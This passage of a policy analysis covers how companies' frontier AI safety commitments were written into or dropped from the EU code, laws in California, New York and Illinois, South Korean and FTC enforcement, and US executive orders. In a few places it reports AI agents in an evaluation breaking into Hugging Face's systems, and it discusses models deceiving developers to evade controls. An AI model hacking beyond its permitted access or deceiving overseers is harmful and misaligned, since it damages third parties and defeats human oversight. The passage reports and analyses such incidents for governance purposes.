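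The final code also dropped a proposed common scale for risk, a change that received less attention. The December draft called for companies to define their levels of risk, where possible, on a "fixed and comparable scale across Signatories", and to follow any AI Office guidance on what was unacceptable. The final code instead requires companies to set measurable levels and justify them. Each company still decides how much risk is too much, as it did under the Seoul pledge and would under the European draft standard on risk management.

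The number of commitments that applied only to models with systemic risk fell from 19 in the December draft to 16 in the March draft and 10 in the final code. The drop overstates the cuts, because much of it came from merging commitments. Outside evaluation, for example, no longer has its own commitment, but it moved to an appendix that signatories must still follow.

### Who signed and who refused

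In August 2025, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, confirmed that the code was an adequate way to show compliance. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) named Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI, Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha among the first signatories. Anthropic and Cohere also signed.

By September 2026, the list had shrunk to 21 companies, according to *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission's page for providers. Three had joined: AI Studio Delta, Black Forest Labs and LINAGORA. Eight little-known companies had left, including Lawise, Cyber Institute and Virtuo Turing, but no major developer had. The Commission does not explain why the eight left. Some may have turned out not to be providers of general-purpose models, in which case the code had never applied to them.

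Fewer of the leading developers have signed the code than signed the Seoul pledge. Nine of the twenty Seoul signatories have signed at least part of it: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. None of the Chinese developers has signed. Some of the others may have no model that the EU's rules cover, but that does not explain why Meta has not signed.

Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and included measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He has a point about outside evaluation, but the code is voluntary, and the chairs were free to include more detail than the Act as long as companies could comply in another way. Kaplan's objection would be stronger if the Commission used the code to judge companies that had refused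 to sign it.

xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It said that it supported AI safety but considered other parts of the Act and the code harmful to innovation, and the copyright rules an overreach. The Commission accepted the partial signature, and xAI must show by other means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. Google signed all three chapters but warned that the rules could slow AI development in Europe.

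These decisions do not closely follow the companies' safety records. xAI, which ranked below Meta in the Future of Life Institute's latest index, signed the safety chapter that Meta refused. Copyright probably mattered more to xAI than safety did, because a company that dislikes one chapter can sign another without changing much about how it trains models.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not enforce the duties until 2 August 2026, a year after they began. Since then, it has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, require safety measures, and restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

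These powers don't yet apply to models released before August 2025, because companies have until 2 August 2027 to make those models comply. These models include Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4, whose late or missing safety reports drew criticism in 2025.

By early December 2026, the Commission did not seem to have announced a fine, a withdrawal or a formal finding against any provider. This is only weak evidence of inaction, because four months is a short time for such a case, requests for information need not be public, and the Commission had said it would take a collaborative and gradual approach. California, by comparison, had already sued OpenAI.

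The Hugging Face break-in would be an obvious case for the AI Office to examine. It happened in July 2026, just before the office's enforcement powers began, but OpenAI had signed the code, which gives signatories five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models. It is unclear whether that deadline applied, because the agents were in an internal evaluation and might have been running on models that OpenAI had not released in the EU. Incident reports go to the AI Office and are not made public, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI filed one.

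The AI Office may also lack the staff to use its powers fully. Farrell and Emborg report that academics, civil society groups and some of the code's drafters wanted the two units responsible for compliance and safety to have almost three times as many staff as they had in mid-2025. It was unclear whether the Commission would provide them.

The signatories have set up a Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs, to help companies apply the code consistently. Companies will have reasonable questions that are easier to settle together, such as when a new model counts as similar to an older one. But the answers could loosen or tighten the code without changing its text, and the people who commented on the drafts have no comparable role in the taskforce. Paskov and colleagues had wanted independent researchers to interpret the code, at least for evaluations. Ayres and Braithwaite's remedy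 for regulatory capture would add public interest groups to the taskforce.

### Whether companies weakened the code

The December draft contains good evidence that companies obtained concessions. The chairs named providers' concerns as a reason for limiting outside assessment and for changing when the safety report was due. The evidence that companies influenced other cuts is weaker. The chairs did not say who had asked them to remove the KPIs, and they had a legal reason for moving discrimination off the main list. Providers also lost some arguments, since outside evaluation remained a requirement although some respondents wanted it to be voluntary.

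The November draft is also a questionable baseline. The chairs called it light in detail, and negotiators often begin by asking for more than they expect to get. Its commitment to "sufficient" testing also left companies more room than the final text, under which a company must fit one of two exemptions.

*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* found matches between the companies' own frameworks and the draft code. Companies could therefore hardly argue that the code's safety measures were impossible. But the overlap also limits how much credit the code deserves, since a leading developer could already have been doing much of what it signed up to do.

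The overlap between the code and companies' existing frameworks varied across the industry. Stelling and colleagues found that the typical framework falls far short of what a company could achieve by combining the best passages from all twelve. Even a code built only from existing practices would therefore require most companies to do more. The European code also went further than almost any framework by requiring signatories to search for unidentified risks and, unless exempt, accept independent evaluation. A public authority can ask for a signatory's full framework and check whether the company follows it.

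The code probably strengthened most signatories' formal commitments, even after the concessions. It is harder to establish whether it changed what they do. The Future of Life Institute found that frameworks became more complete as compliance deadlines approached, but California's deadlines fell in the same period, and either set of deadlines could explain the improvement.

Anthropic signed the code in summer 2025 but still removed its commitment to pause when it rewrote its framework in February 2026, which is evidence that the code has limits. Signatories must restrict or hold back a model whose risks they judge unacceptable, but they set the criteria for that judgement themselves. It is unclear whether the AI Office would accept the argument that a risk is tolerable because competitors' models already pose it. If it did, Anthropic could easily reconcile its new policy with its commitment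 under the code.

Mistral may be the best test of whether the code achieved something the Seoul pledge did not. It signed both, and by mid-2026 it still had not published the framework it had promised in Seoul. The code requires it to give the AI Office a framework if any of its models counts as having systemic risk. But companies need to publish only a summary, and only where this helps to assess or reduce the risks, so the public might not know whether Mistral has written a framework or how thorough it is.

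## How legislatures write company frameworks into law

Companies can rewrite their own safety frameworks whenever they like. A legislature that wants their promises to last can put a rule in the statute, such as a ban on releasing any model that poses an unreasonable risk of mass casualties, or it can require each company to publish and follow its own rule.

A law that only requires a company to follow its own safety framework does little to stop the company from changing that framework. Suppose a framework forbids the release of a new model until a filter against biological misuse works, and the filter is three months late. With no law, the company can release the model anyway and lose some trust. If a statute requires the company to follow its framework, the release would be illegal today, but the company could amend the framework and release the model legally next week. If a statute instead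 bans unreasonably dangerous releases, the company gains nothing by amending its framework, because the legal duty doesn't depend on it.

California's legislature has passed a bill of each kind. State senator Scott Wiener wrote both and presented them as codification. ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures* reports that he called SB 1047, the 2024 bill, a "commonsense measure" to codify commitments that large AI companies had already made.

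### SB 1047 and SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. He then convened a group of experts, and Wiener based SB 53 on their recommendations. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The comparison below uses the texts of the California Legislature's *SB 1047* (2024) and *SB 53* (2025).

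| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations at a cost above $100 million, or of costly adaptations of them | Developers of models above 10^26 calculations, with the main duties only for those with revenue above $500 million a year |
| Dangerous models | No release, and no use beyond training, testing or legal compliance, if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban |
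| Safety document | A protocol, written before training, that meets a duty of reasonable care | A published framework on ten subjects, which the company must follow |
| Shutdown | The developer must be able to shut the model down promptly | No requirement |
| Changes to the document | Publish the new version within 30 days | Publish the new version and a justification within 30 days |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None, but the framework must describe the company's use of third parties |
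| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Largest penalty | For violations that cause harm or imminent danger, 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

Of the provisions in the two bills, the ban on unreasonably dangerous releases came closest to the Seoul pledge not to develop or deploy a model whose risks a company cannot contain. SB 53 instead requires a company to describe how it sets thresholds and applies safeguards. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), which analysed SB 53 shortly before it passed, noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these descriptions. As under the Seoul pledge, a company can comply by setting a threshold that no model will reach.

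SB 1047 also required a developer to state its protocol's requirements objectively and in enough detail for a third party to tell whether the company had followed them. SB 53 penalises a company for failing to follow its framework but has no such clause. If Amazon's framework promises "appropriate safeguards", the attorney general would have to persuade a court that the safeguards Amazon chose were not appropriate.

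SB 53 is stronger than SB 1047 on some points. A company must explain changes to its framework as well as publish them, and it must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about those risks or about whether it is following its framework, unless it made the statement in good faith and on reasonable grounds. These duties are now in force, whereas SB 1047 never took effect.

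### What California cut in the last weeks

In July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that SB 53 would require the largest companies to disclose their safety practices. By September, legislators had narrowed the bill again. They dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and took away the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers. The Assembly committee listed the changes and said they were meant to address opponents' concerns. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

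This is another case of what Bowen called policy reduction, in which supporters ask for less so that more people will approve. Newsom signed the reduced bill, but the cuts mostly removed outsiders' means of checking and punishing companies and left the duty to publish intact. The largest fine for one violation is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company at the revenue threshold, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

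The narrower whistleblower protections matter more because SB 53 bans so little. They cover only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Other employees are protected only by California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of illegal conduct. An engineer outside the safety team who reports that a release is dangerous but legal may therefore have little protection. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) traces this gap to the late amendments.

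Another cut limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm. A company must report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. It must also report harm from a catastrophe, meaning more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or over $1 billion in damage. If a model deceives its developer to get round controls, the company must report it only when the deception shows materially greater catastrophic risk. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems without injuring anyone. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not apply to the break-in and that Wiener called the narrower law a mistake.

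SB 1047 might have covered the break-in, because it defined an incident as anything that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, including a model acting on its own "other than at the request of a user". OpenAI could have argued that the break-in did not raise that risk, but it would have had to argue this to the attorney general within 72 hours, the deadline given in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024).

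### New York's two versions of one law

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, legislators had already agreed to replace much of it. She signed the replacement on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| | As passed in June 2025 | As amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models and developers covered | Models trained with more than 10^26 calculations at a cost above $100 million | California's definition of a frontier model, with the main duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million |
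| Dangerous models | No release if it would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban |
| Safety document | A written protocol and appropriate safeguards | A published framework, which the company must follow |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Largest penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
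| Oversight | The attorney general | An office in the Department of Financial Services, with power to write rules |

New York, like California, replaced a rule in the statute with one that the company writes, but it did so within one law and in nine months. Hochul objected in a memorandum that the original bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). This is a fair criticism of a phrase such as "unreasonable risk", which a developer would have to interpret before any court had. But the amended law is no more specific about what makes a model too dangerous, and it leaves that decision to the developer.

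Matching California also had a practical advantage, since a company can write one framework for both states. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that Newsom had described his law as a blueprint for other states. Copying California's wording also copies its weaknesses, and a legislature that wants a stricter rule now has to justify departing from that wording.

New York kept some of its own provisions, including a 72-hour reporting deadline. A company that operates in both states must in practice prepare to meet that deadline, even if California would allow it 15 days. Davis Wright Tremaine also reports that New York's Department of Financial Services has broad rulemaking and enforcement powers. The department could use them to require more precise frameworks without another vote by the legislature, though it could probably also loosen its rules.

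### Audits of a company's own rules

In early July 2026, Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), it closely follows the definitions and structure of the California and New York laws. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Its main addition, described in Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), is that large developers must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year from 1 January 2028.

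Illinois adopted an audit requirement like the one California's legislators had removed from SB 53 ten months earlier, but set it to start before 2030, the year they had planned. The law also sets requirements for auditors' access to information and for publishing the results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

An auditor compares a company's conduct with its own framework. If the framework promises tests every six months and the last one was eight months ago, the auditor can report a breach, but there is little to report if the company has changed "every six months" to "regularly". Audits therefore deter companies from breaking precise promises, but they also give them a reason to write vague ones. SB 1047 dealt with this by requiring both an audit and a protocol detailed enough to audit.

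Auditors also need rules, because the companies they examine pay them. Newsom signed two bills on outside checks in September 2026. AB 1405, by Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, began as a plan to make AI auditors enrol with the state, which would let the public report their misconduct. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, began as a plan for the state to approve private bodies that would certify AI models, and to give certified developers some protection in lawsuits over harm.

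Under SB 813's original plan, a private body would set the standard instead, so a developer could not loosen it alone and the legislature would not have to update it as the technology changed. But developers could choose among competing certifiers, and might choose the least demanding one and be rewarded with protection in lawsuits. The plan's success would depend on how strictly the state approved and supervised the certifiers.

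California may still put more of the rules in the statute. On 18 November, the state published recommendations for further legislation, including safety and security standards and continuing oversight of developers (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*). Officials can also tighten the existing law as they implement it. In *Trust but Verify*, a guide to implementing SB 53 and similar laws, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) write that California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed frameworks should be. They regard the law as a way to gather evidence for later rules, by trusting companies to design their own practices and giving officials the means to verify them. On that view, it was reasonable to leave the standards open in 2025, but the late amendments also reduced the evidence available, since California does not require companies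 to report incidents like the Hugging Face break-in.

### South Korea's postponed fines

South Korea, which co-hosted the Seoul summit, passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, and the act took effect on 22 January 2026. Developers of the most powerful models must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and have a system for responding to safety incidents. Companies must also tell users when they are dealing with generative AI.

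The government announced that it would generally not impose fines for at least a year, to give companies time to prepare. The maximum fine was already small, at 30 million won (about $20,000). A developer that neglected its safety duties could be fined only if it also ignored an official order to correct the problem.

The EU and South Korea both gave companies more time. The EU postponed its duties for high-risk systems through amendments that the member states had to approve, and the new dates appear in the law. South Korea's duties apply in full, but a ministry decided not to punish breaches for a while. That decision needed far fewer approvals than an amendment and is just as easy to reverse. A company that reads only South Korea's act would think the regime is stricter than it is.

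The delay may do little harm if companies use it to prepare, and officials can still investigate and give orders. It is a more serious change if the government extends it each time it is about to expire.

### When a broken promise counts as deception

American officials can sometimes enforce a promise that no AI law covers. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. Under a policy the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) adopted in 1983, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something important enough to affect their choices.

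The FTC uses this power mostly against false advertising and fraudulent marketing, but it has also used it against companies that broke their own privacy policies. In 2011, it accused Facebook of sharing information that the company had told users they could keep private. Facebook settled and accepted an order governing its conduct. In 2019, it paid $5 billion after the FTC concluded that it had violated the order. No statute had required most of the original promises, but Facebook became liable because it had made them to the public and broken them.

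The same reasoning could apply to a frontier safety framework. Suppose a hospital buys access to a model partly because the developer says it runs tests for dangerous behaviour on every release, but the developer skipped them. The statement was false, a reasonable buyer could rely on it, and it affected the purchase.

Most safety promises fit the law on deception less well. OpenAI's pledge to give a fifth of its computing power to one research team probably influenced few people's decision to subscribe to ChatGPT. The companies made the Seoul commitments to governments rather than consumers, although they also publicised them. A promise to "empower" a safety team is too vague to prove false. If a company openly changes its framework before it changes its conduct, it has misled nobody about what it will do next, so the FTC could hardly have accused Anthropic of deception for dropping its commitment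 to pause.

The remedies are also limited. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. It has to obtain an order, as it did with Facebook, and can seek penalties if the company violates that order. Customers cannot sue under the FTC Act, so enforcement depends on the FTC's priorities.

The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it had opened a broad inquiry into the safety of AI systems, including those of Anthropic and OpenAI. The inquiry concerns possible unfair or deceptive acts and harm to consumers, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Two weeks later, Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the FTC had issued subpoenas to both companies. Each subpoena runs to more than 50 pages and covers safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic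 subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The subpoenas also cover marketing materials, which suggests that the FTC wants to compare the companies' public statements with what happened.

But the FTC could bring a case without relying on any promise. The News International reports that the agency is looking closely at whether the companies took reasonable precautions, which is a question of unfairness. It also reports that the chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has suggested that developers should be liable for harm if they instruct agents in cybersecurity tests that result in hacks. An unfairness case would set a minimum standard of care for everyone, including companies that made no promises. As of early December, the FTC did not seem to have accused either company of breaking the law.

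State officials have similar powers. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection law in October. SB 53 makes it easier for California's attorney general to act against false statements about catastrophic risk, because he doesn't have to show that they affected anyone's purchase.

### Does codification freeze promises or protect them?

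Some people worry that companies will promise less once courts can enforce their promises. A company that writes a strict framework under SB 53 risks a penalty whenever it falls short, while one with a loose framework risks very little. Lawyers will therefore want to remove numbers, deadlines and the word "will". Critics have long made a similar complaint about American privacy enforcement, which they say led companies to write broad privacy policies that are almost impossible to break.

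The opposing argument is that companies loosen their promises even without a law, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta did before SB 53 took effect. A statute at least requires them to keep addressing the same topics. Anthropic can change its thresholds, but as long as SB 53 covers it, it must keep publishing a framework that discusses thresholds, third-party assessment and internal use. The law also applies to large developers that published little voluntarily.

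In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties. It said that its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and could go beyond what the law required. This lets the company keep ambitious goals without risking a fine for missing them, which is better than deleting them. But it also means that most outsiders read a document that Anthropic is not legally required to follow. The law's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk still applies to both documents.

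In the best-known case of backsliding, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. The commitment was in the company's voluntary policy, so it is unclear whether SB 53 required Anthropic to justify the change. The law probably did not cause the change, because Anthropic gave competition as its main reason and its promises had been getting looser since 2024.

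In the third episode, The Midas Project alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated High for cyberattacks, without the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that its framework required at that level. According to Fortune, OpenAI answered that the framework required them only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. OpenAI acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous and said it would clarify it. A watchdog could now accuse the company of breaking the law as well as its own commitments, which gives the complaint more weight. But the ambiguity helped OpenAI, which had written the framework and would also write the clarification.

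The best evidence for the protective effect is the Future of Life Institute's finding that frameworks became more complete as legal deadlines approached. That finding is more about how much the frameworks cover than about how strict they are. Together with the three episodes, it suggests that laws like SB 53 have made frameworks more complete without making their central promises firmer. The evidence covers less than a year, comes mostly from two companies, and cannot show how much more the companies would have loosened their promises without a law.

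Small changes to the statutes could give companies less reason to write vague frameworks. Under SB 53, a company has 30 days to publish a changed framework and the reasons for the change. It could therefore amend a rule, release a model the next day that the old rule would have blocked, and explain the amendment a month later. The report it must publish with the model has to include the steps it took to follow its framework, but need not mention the old rule. A legislature could require notice before a weaker rule takes effect and apply the old rule to any model already in training. SB 1047's requirement that a third party be able to check a company's commitments would also stop companies from avoiding a breach through vague wording.

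A legislature can stop a company from amending a promise only by putting the promise itself in the statute. Legislators are then responsible for getting the rule right, and a bad threshold could last for years. California's threshold of 10^26 calculations, for example, has no direct connection with danger, and state officials can only recommend changing it. A fixed duty not to release unreasonably dangerous models would take longer to become outdated than a numerical threshold, but developers would be less certain what it required. Newsom vetoed a bill that contained such a duty, and Hochul signed one only after legislators agreed to replace much of it. Both decided before the incidents of 2026, which gave legislators a much clearer idea of what the duty might have to cover.

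## How a change of government alters commitments

California, New York and Illinois put developers' duties into statutes, which only another legislative vote can change. Presidents Biden and Trump have both relied on voluntary pledges and executive orders. A president can revoke a predecessor's order in a day, and no rule requires a new administration to ask companies whether they are keeping promises they made to the previous one.

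### Biden's order and its revocation

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, three months after AI companies made their first pledges to the White House. The companies had promised to share information about risks, without saying exactly what or when. The order made part of that promise compulsory under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Anyone training a model with more than 10^26 calculations had to report to the Commerce Department on the training, the security of the weights and the results of red-teaming. The department proposed a detailed rule for regular reports in September 2024 but had not finished it when Biden left office.

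Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. According to AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, the order covered privacy, algorithmic discrimination and job disruption as well as model testing, so companies and agencies lost guidance on all of these.

The revocation did not cancel the July 2023 pledges, which the companies had made separately. The companies had said the pledges would last until regulations covering the same issues came into force. No such federal regulations have, so by their own terms the pledges still apply. But the officials who had obtained them were gone, and nobody had set up a way to monitor compliance, even while Biden was president.

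Biden's officials chose 10^26 calculations as the order's interim threshold, to apply until the Commerce Department wrote a better one. The number has outlasted the order, and California and New York still use it in their laws to help determine which developers they regulate.

### The American institute after Biden

The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 as part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In August 2024, the institute reached agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release.

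The US AI Safety Institute continued to operate after President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it the narrower mission of testing models for national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and examining AI systems from rival countries. Lutnick also wanted it to oppose foreign regulation that he considered a burden on American companies.

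Testing before release continued after the change of government. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes CAISI's voluntary agreements with major developers and traces the process back to the Biden administration. A plausible reason it continued is that the agreements belonged to an agency rather than to the president personally, and dealt with weapons and hacking, which worried officials of both parties. An institute that had worked mostly on bias in hiring software would probably have fared worse under the new administration.

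In April 2026 the administration hired a director for CAISI and fired him within days, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) names Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, as acting director. By November the centre still had no permanent director. It had also been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump ordered agencies in September to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

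The centre had also stopped publishing its findings on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that the White House could soften the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. Others think working closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money.

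The claim about reporting lines comes from anonymous sources, and the White House did not answer specific questions about it. The absence of published reports is easier to confirm and probably matters more. When the centre published its findings, outsiders could compare them with a developer's own safety report. Now the government can keep testing models under the same agreements without the public learning anything from the results.

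### The Pentagon and Anthropic's limits on military use

The Trump administration had little interest in enforcing the 2023 pledges, but in February 2026 it tried hard to change a commitment that Anthropic had made on its own. Anthropic, which had a $200 million Pentagon contract, refused to let the military use its models for AI-controlled weapons or the mass surveillance of Americans. A source told CNN that Anthropic thought AI was not reliable enough to operate weapons, and that no laws yet covered its use in mass surveillance.

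On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until that Friday to drop the limits. Duffy and Eadicicco report in *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* that Anthropic would otherwise lose the contract and be labeled a supply chain risk, which amounts to a government blacklist. Hegseth also planned to invoke the Defense Production Act, which Biden had used to make developers report their safety tests. The law remained in force after the change of president, but Hegseth was now threatening to use it to make a developer remove a safeguard.

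Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped its earlier commitment to pause, on the same day as Hegseth's demand. Duffy and Eadicicco could not tell whether the two were connected. A direct connection seems unlikely, because a complete rewrite takes time to prepare and Hegseth's demand concerned what the military could do with existing models, not when Anthropic would stop training new ones. Anthropic did cite Washington's anti-regulatory mood as one of its reasons, so the administration may have influenced the rewrite indirectly.

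Anthropic kept the two military limits that the government had attacked and gave up its promise to pause, which no official had publicly asked it to drop. This may be because a pause would have put Anthropic behind every rival in every market, whereas the military limits mainly endangered its business with the government. The limits were also simple enough for employees and customers to notice if the company abandoned them.

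Anthropic refused the ultimatum. On 27 February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon and said the deal contained similar limits. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency kept working with Anthropic even after Hegseth moved in March to remove the company from military work.

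Anthropic sued in March, arguing that the government was punishing it for its views. A federal judge in California blocked the government's measures in late March while the case continued, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a second designation, which the Pentagon had made under a different law. Neither ruling settled whether the government had acted lawfully.

Winning these cases could protect Anthropic's freedom to keep its limits, but it would not prevent the company from later dropping them and selling its models for autonomous weapons. The episode also shows how a government can use its position as a large customer to put pressure on a voluntary commitment without passing a law. By the end of September, the two sides were on good enough terms for Amodei to sign an accord with Trump at the White House.

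### Voluntary review in June 2026

Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, brought back some federal scrutiny of new models. The law firm Lewis Brisbois, in *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity* (2026), calls it a notable departure for an administration that had revoked Biden's order and usually resisted anything that might slow innovation. Officials seem to have changed their minds because of the risk of cyberattacks.

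Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, reports that Trump had planned to sign a broader version of the order on 21 May but postponed it because he disliked "certain aspects". He reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders. Sacks had by then left his post as the White House's AI adviser, and he now sits on the president's council of technology advisers.

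The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) summarises the result, and Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) explains what developers may do under the order.

| | Biden's order, October 2023 | Trump's order, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those trained with more than 10^26 calculations | Those with advanced cyber capabilities, as judged by a classified testing process |
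| Who decides | The developer, by counting calculations | The director of the NSA, in consultation with other officials |
| What the government gets | The company's own test results | Access to the model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it |
| Is it compulsory? | Yes | No, and the order rules out licensing |

The 2026 order is weaker because a developer can decline, but it is better designed in two respects. Officials can examine the model themselves instead of relying on a report from the company, and the definition depends on what a model can do rather than the computing power used to train it. A small model that was very good at hacking would have fallen below Biden's threshold but could meet Trump's definition.

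The drawback is that the testing process is classified, so outsiders may never learn that a model has qualified. Officials had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework for reviews. They finished on time, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, but Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had not seen the details before a White House briefing a few days later. Semafor reported that the framework would probably resemble the testing already under way. The White House decided not to publish the framework, and Fortune quoted a reaction in its headline, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). A company that was not invited to the briefing would have to decide whether to join the framework without having read it.

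### The accord beside the 2023 pledges

On 29 September 2026, after the summer's hacking incidents, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a document one page long. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists its four layers, which companies are to adopt in addition to any other precautions:

1. Internal controls that watch each model for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, both in training and after release, and keep it from hacking or getting into technical systems unexpectedly.
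2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and fixes problems.
3. An independent external auditor that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees the controls and receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Crowell & Moring treats the accord and Biden's 2023 pledges as examples of a common federal approach, but their contents overlap less than that suggests.

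| Promise in July 2023 | Counterpart in the accord |
|---|---|
| Red-team major new models | Monitoring for some of the same dangers, including during training, but not for societal harms such as bias |
| Share information with each other and with governments | Regular meetings between the signatories |
| Protect model weights | None |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | None |
| Mark AI-generated sound and images | None |
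| Publish reports on models | None. The internal team and auditor report to the board |
| Research societal risks and empower trust and safety teams | An internal team, but no research |
| Build AI that helps with large problems | None |

The biggest loss is the duty to publish reports, so a company could keep every promise in the accord without outsiders ever seeing proof. The accord does not cancel the old promises, so a company that signed both should still publish its reports, but a company that signed only in 2026 never made that promise to the White House.

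The accord provides for stronger checks than the 2023 commitments. It defines the internal team's job, whereas the 2023 promise about trust and safety teams was vague. It also adds an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for fixing problems, neither of which the 2023 signatories had promised. The explicit control on models that hack other systems is also new, and it addresses what had gone wrong that summer.

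But companies have a lot of freedom in choosing the auditor. Business Standard points out that the accord neither appoints a common auditor nor requires a single testing method, and that it accepts either an auditor or an "evaluator". Two signatories could both comply by hiring firms that look at different systems in different ways. Nobody could compare the results, even if the companies published them.

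Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Zuckerberg described it as a start. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way of enforcing it. The accord's suggestion that a law may make sense "over time" is weaker than what the Biden White House said about its own pledges.

### Who signed and who only attended

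The signatories were Sundar Pichai for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. All of these companies except xAI had also signed the White House pledges in 2023.

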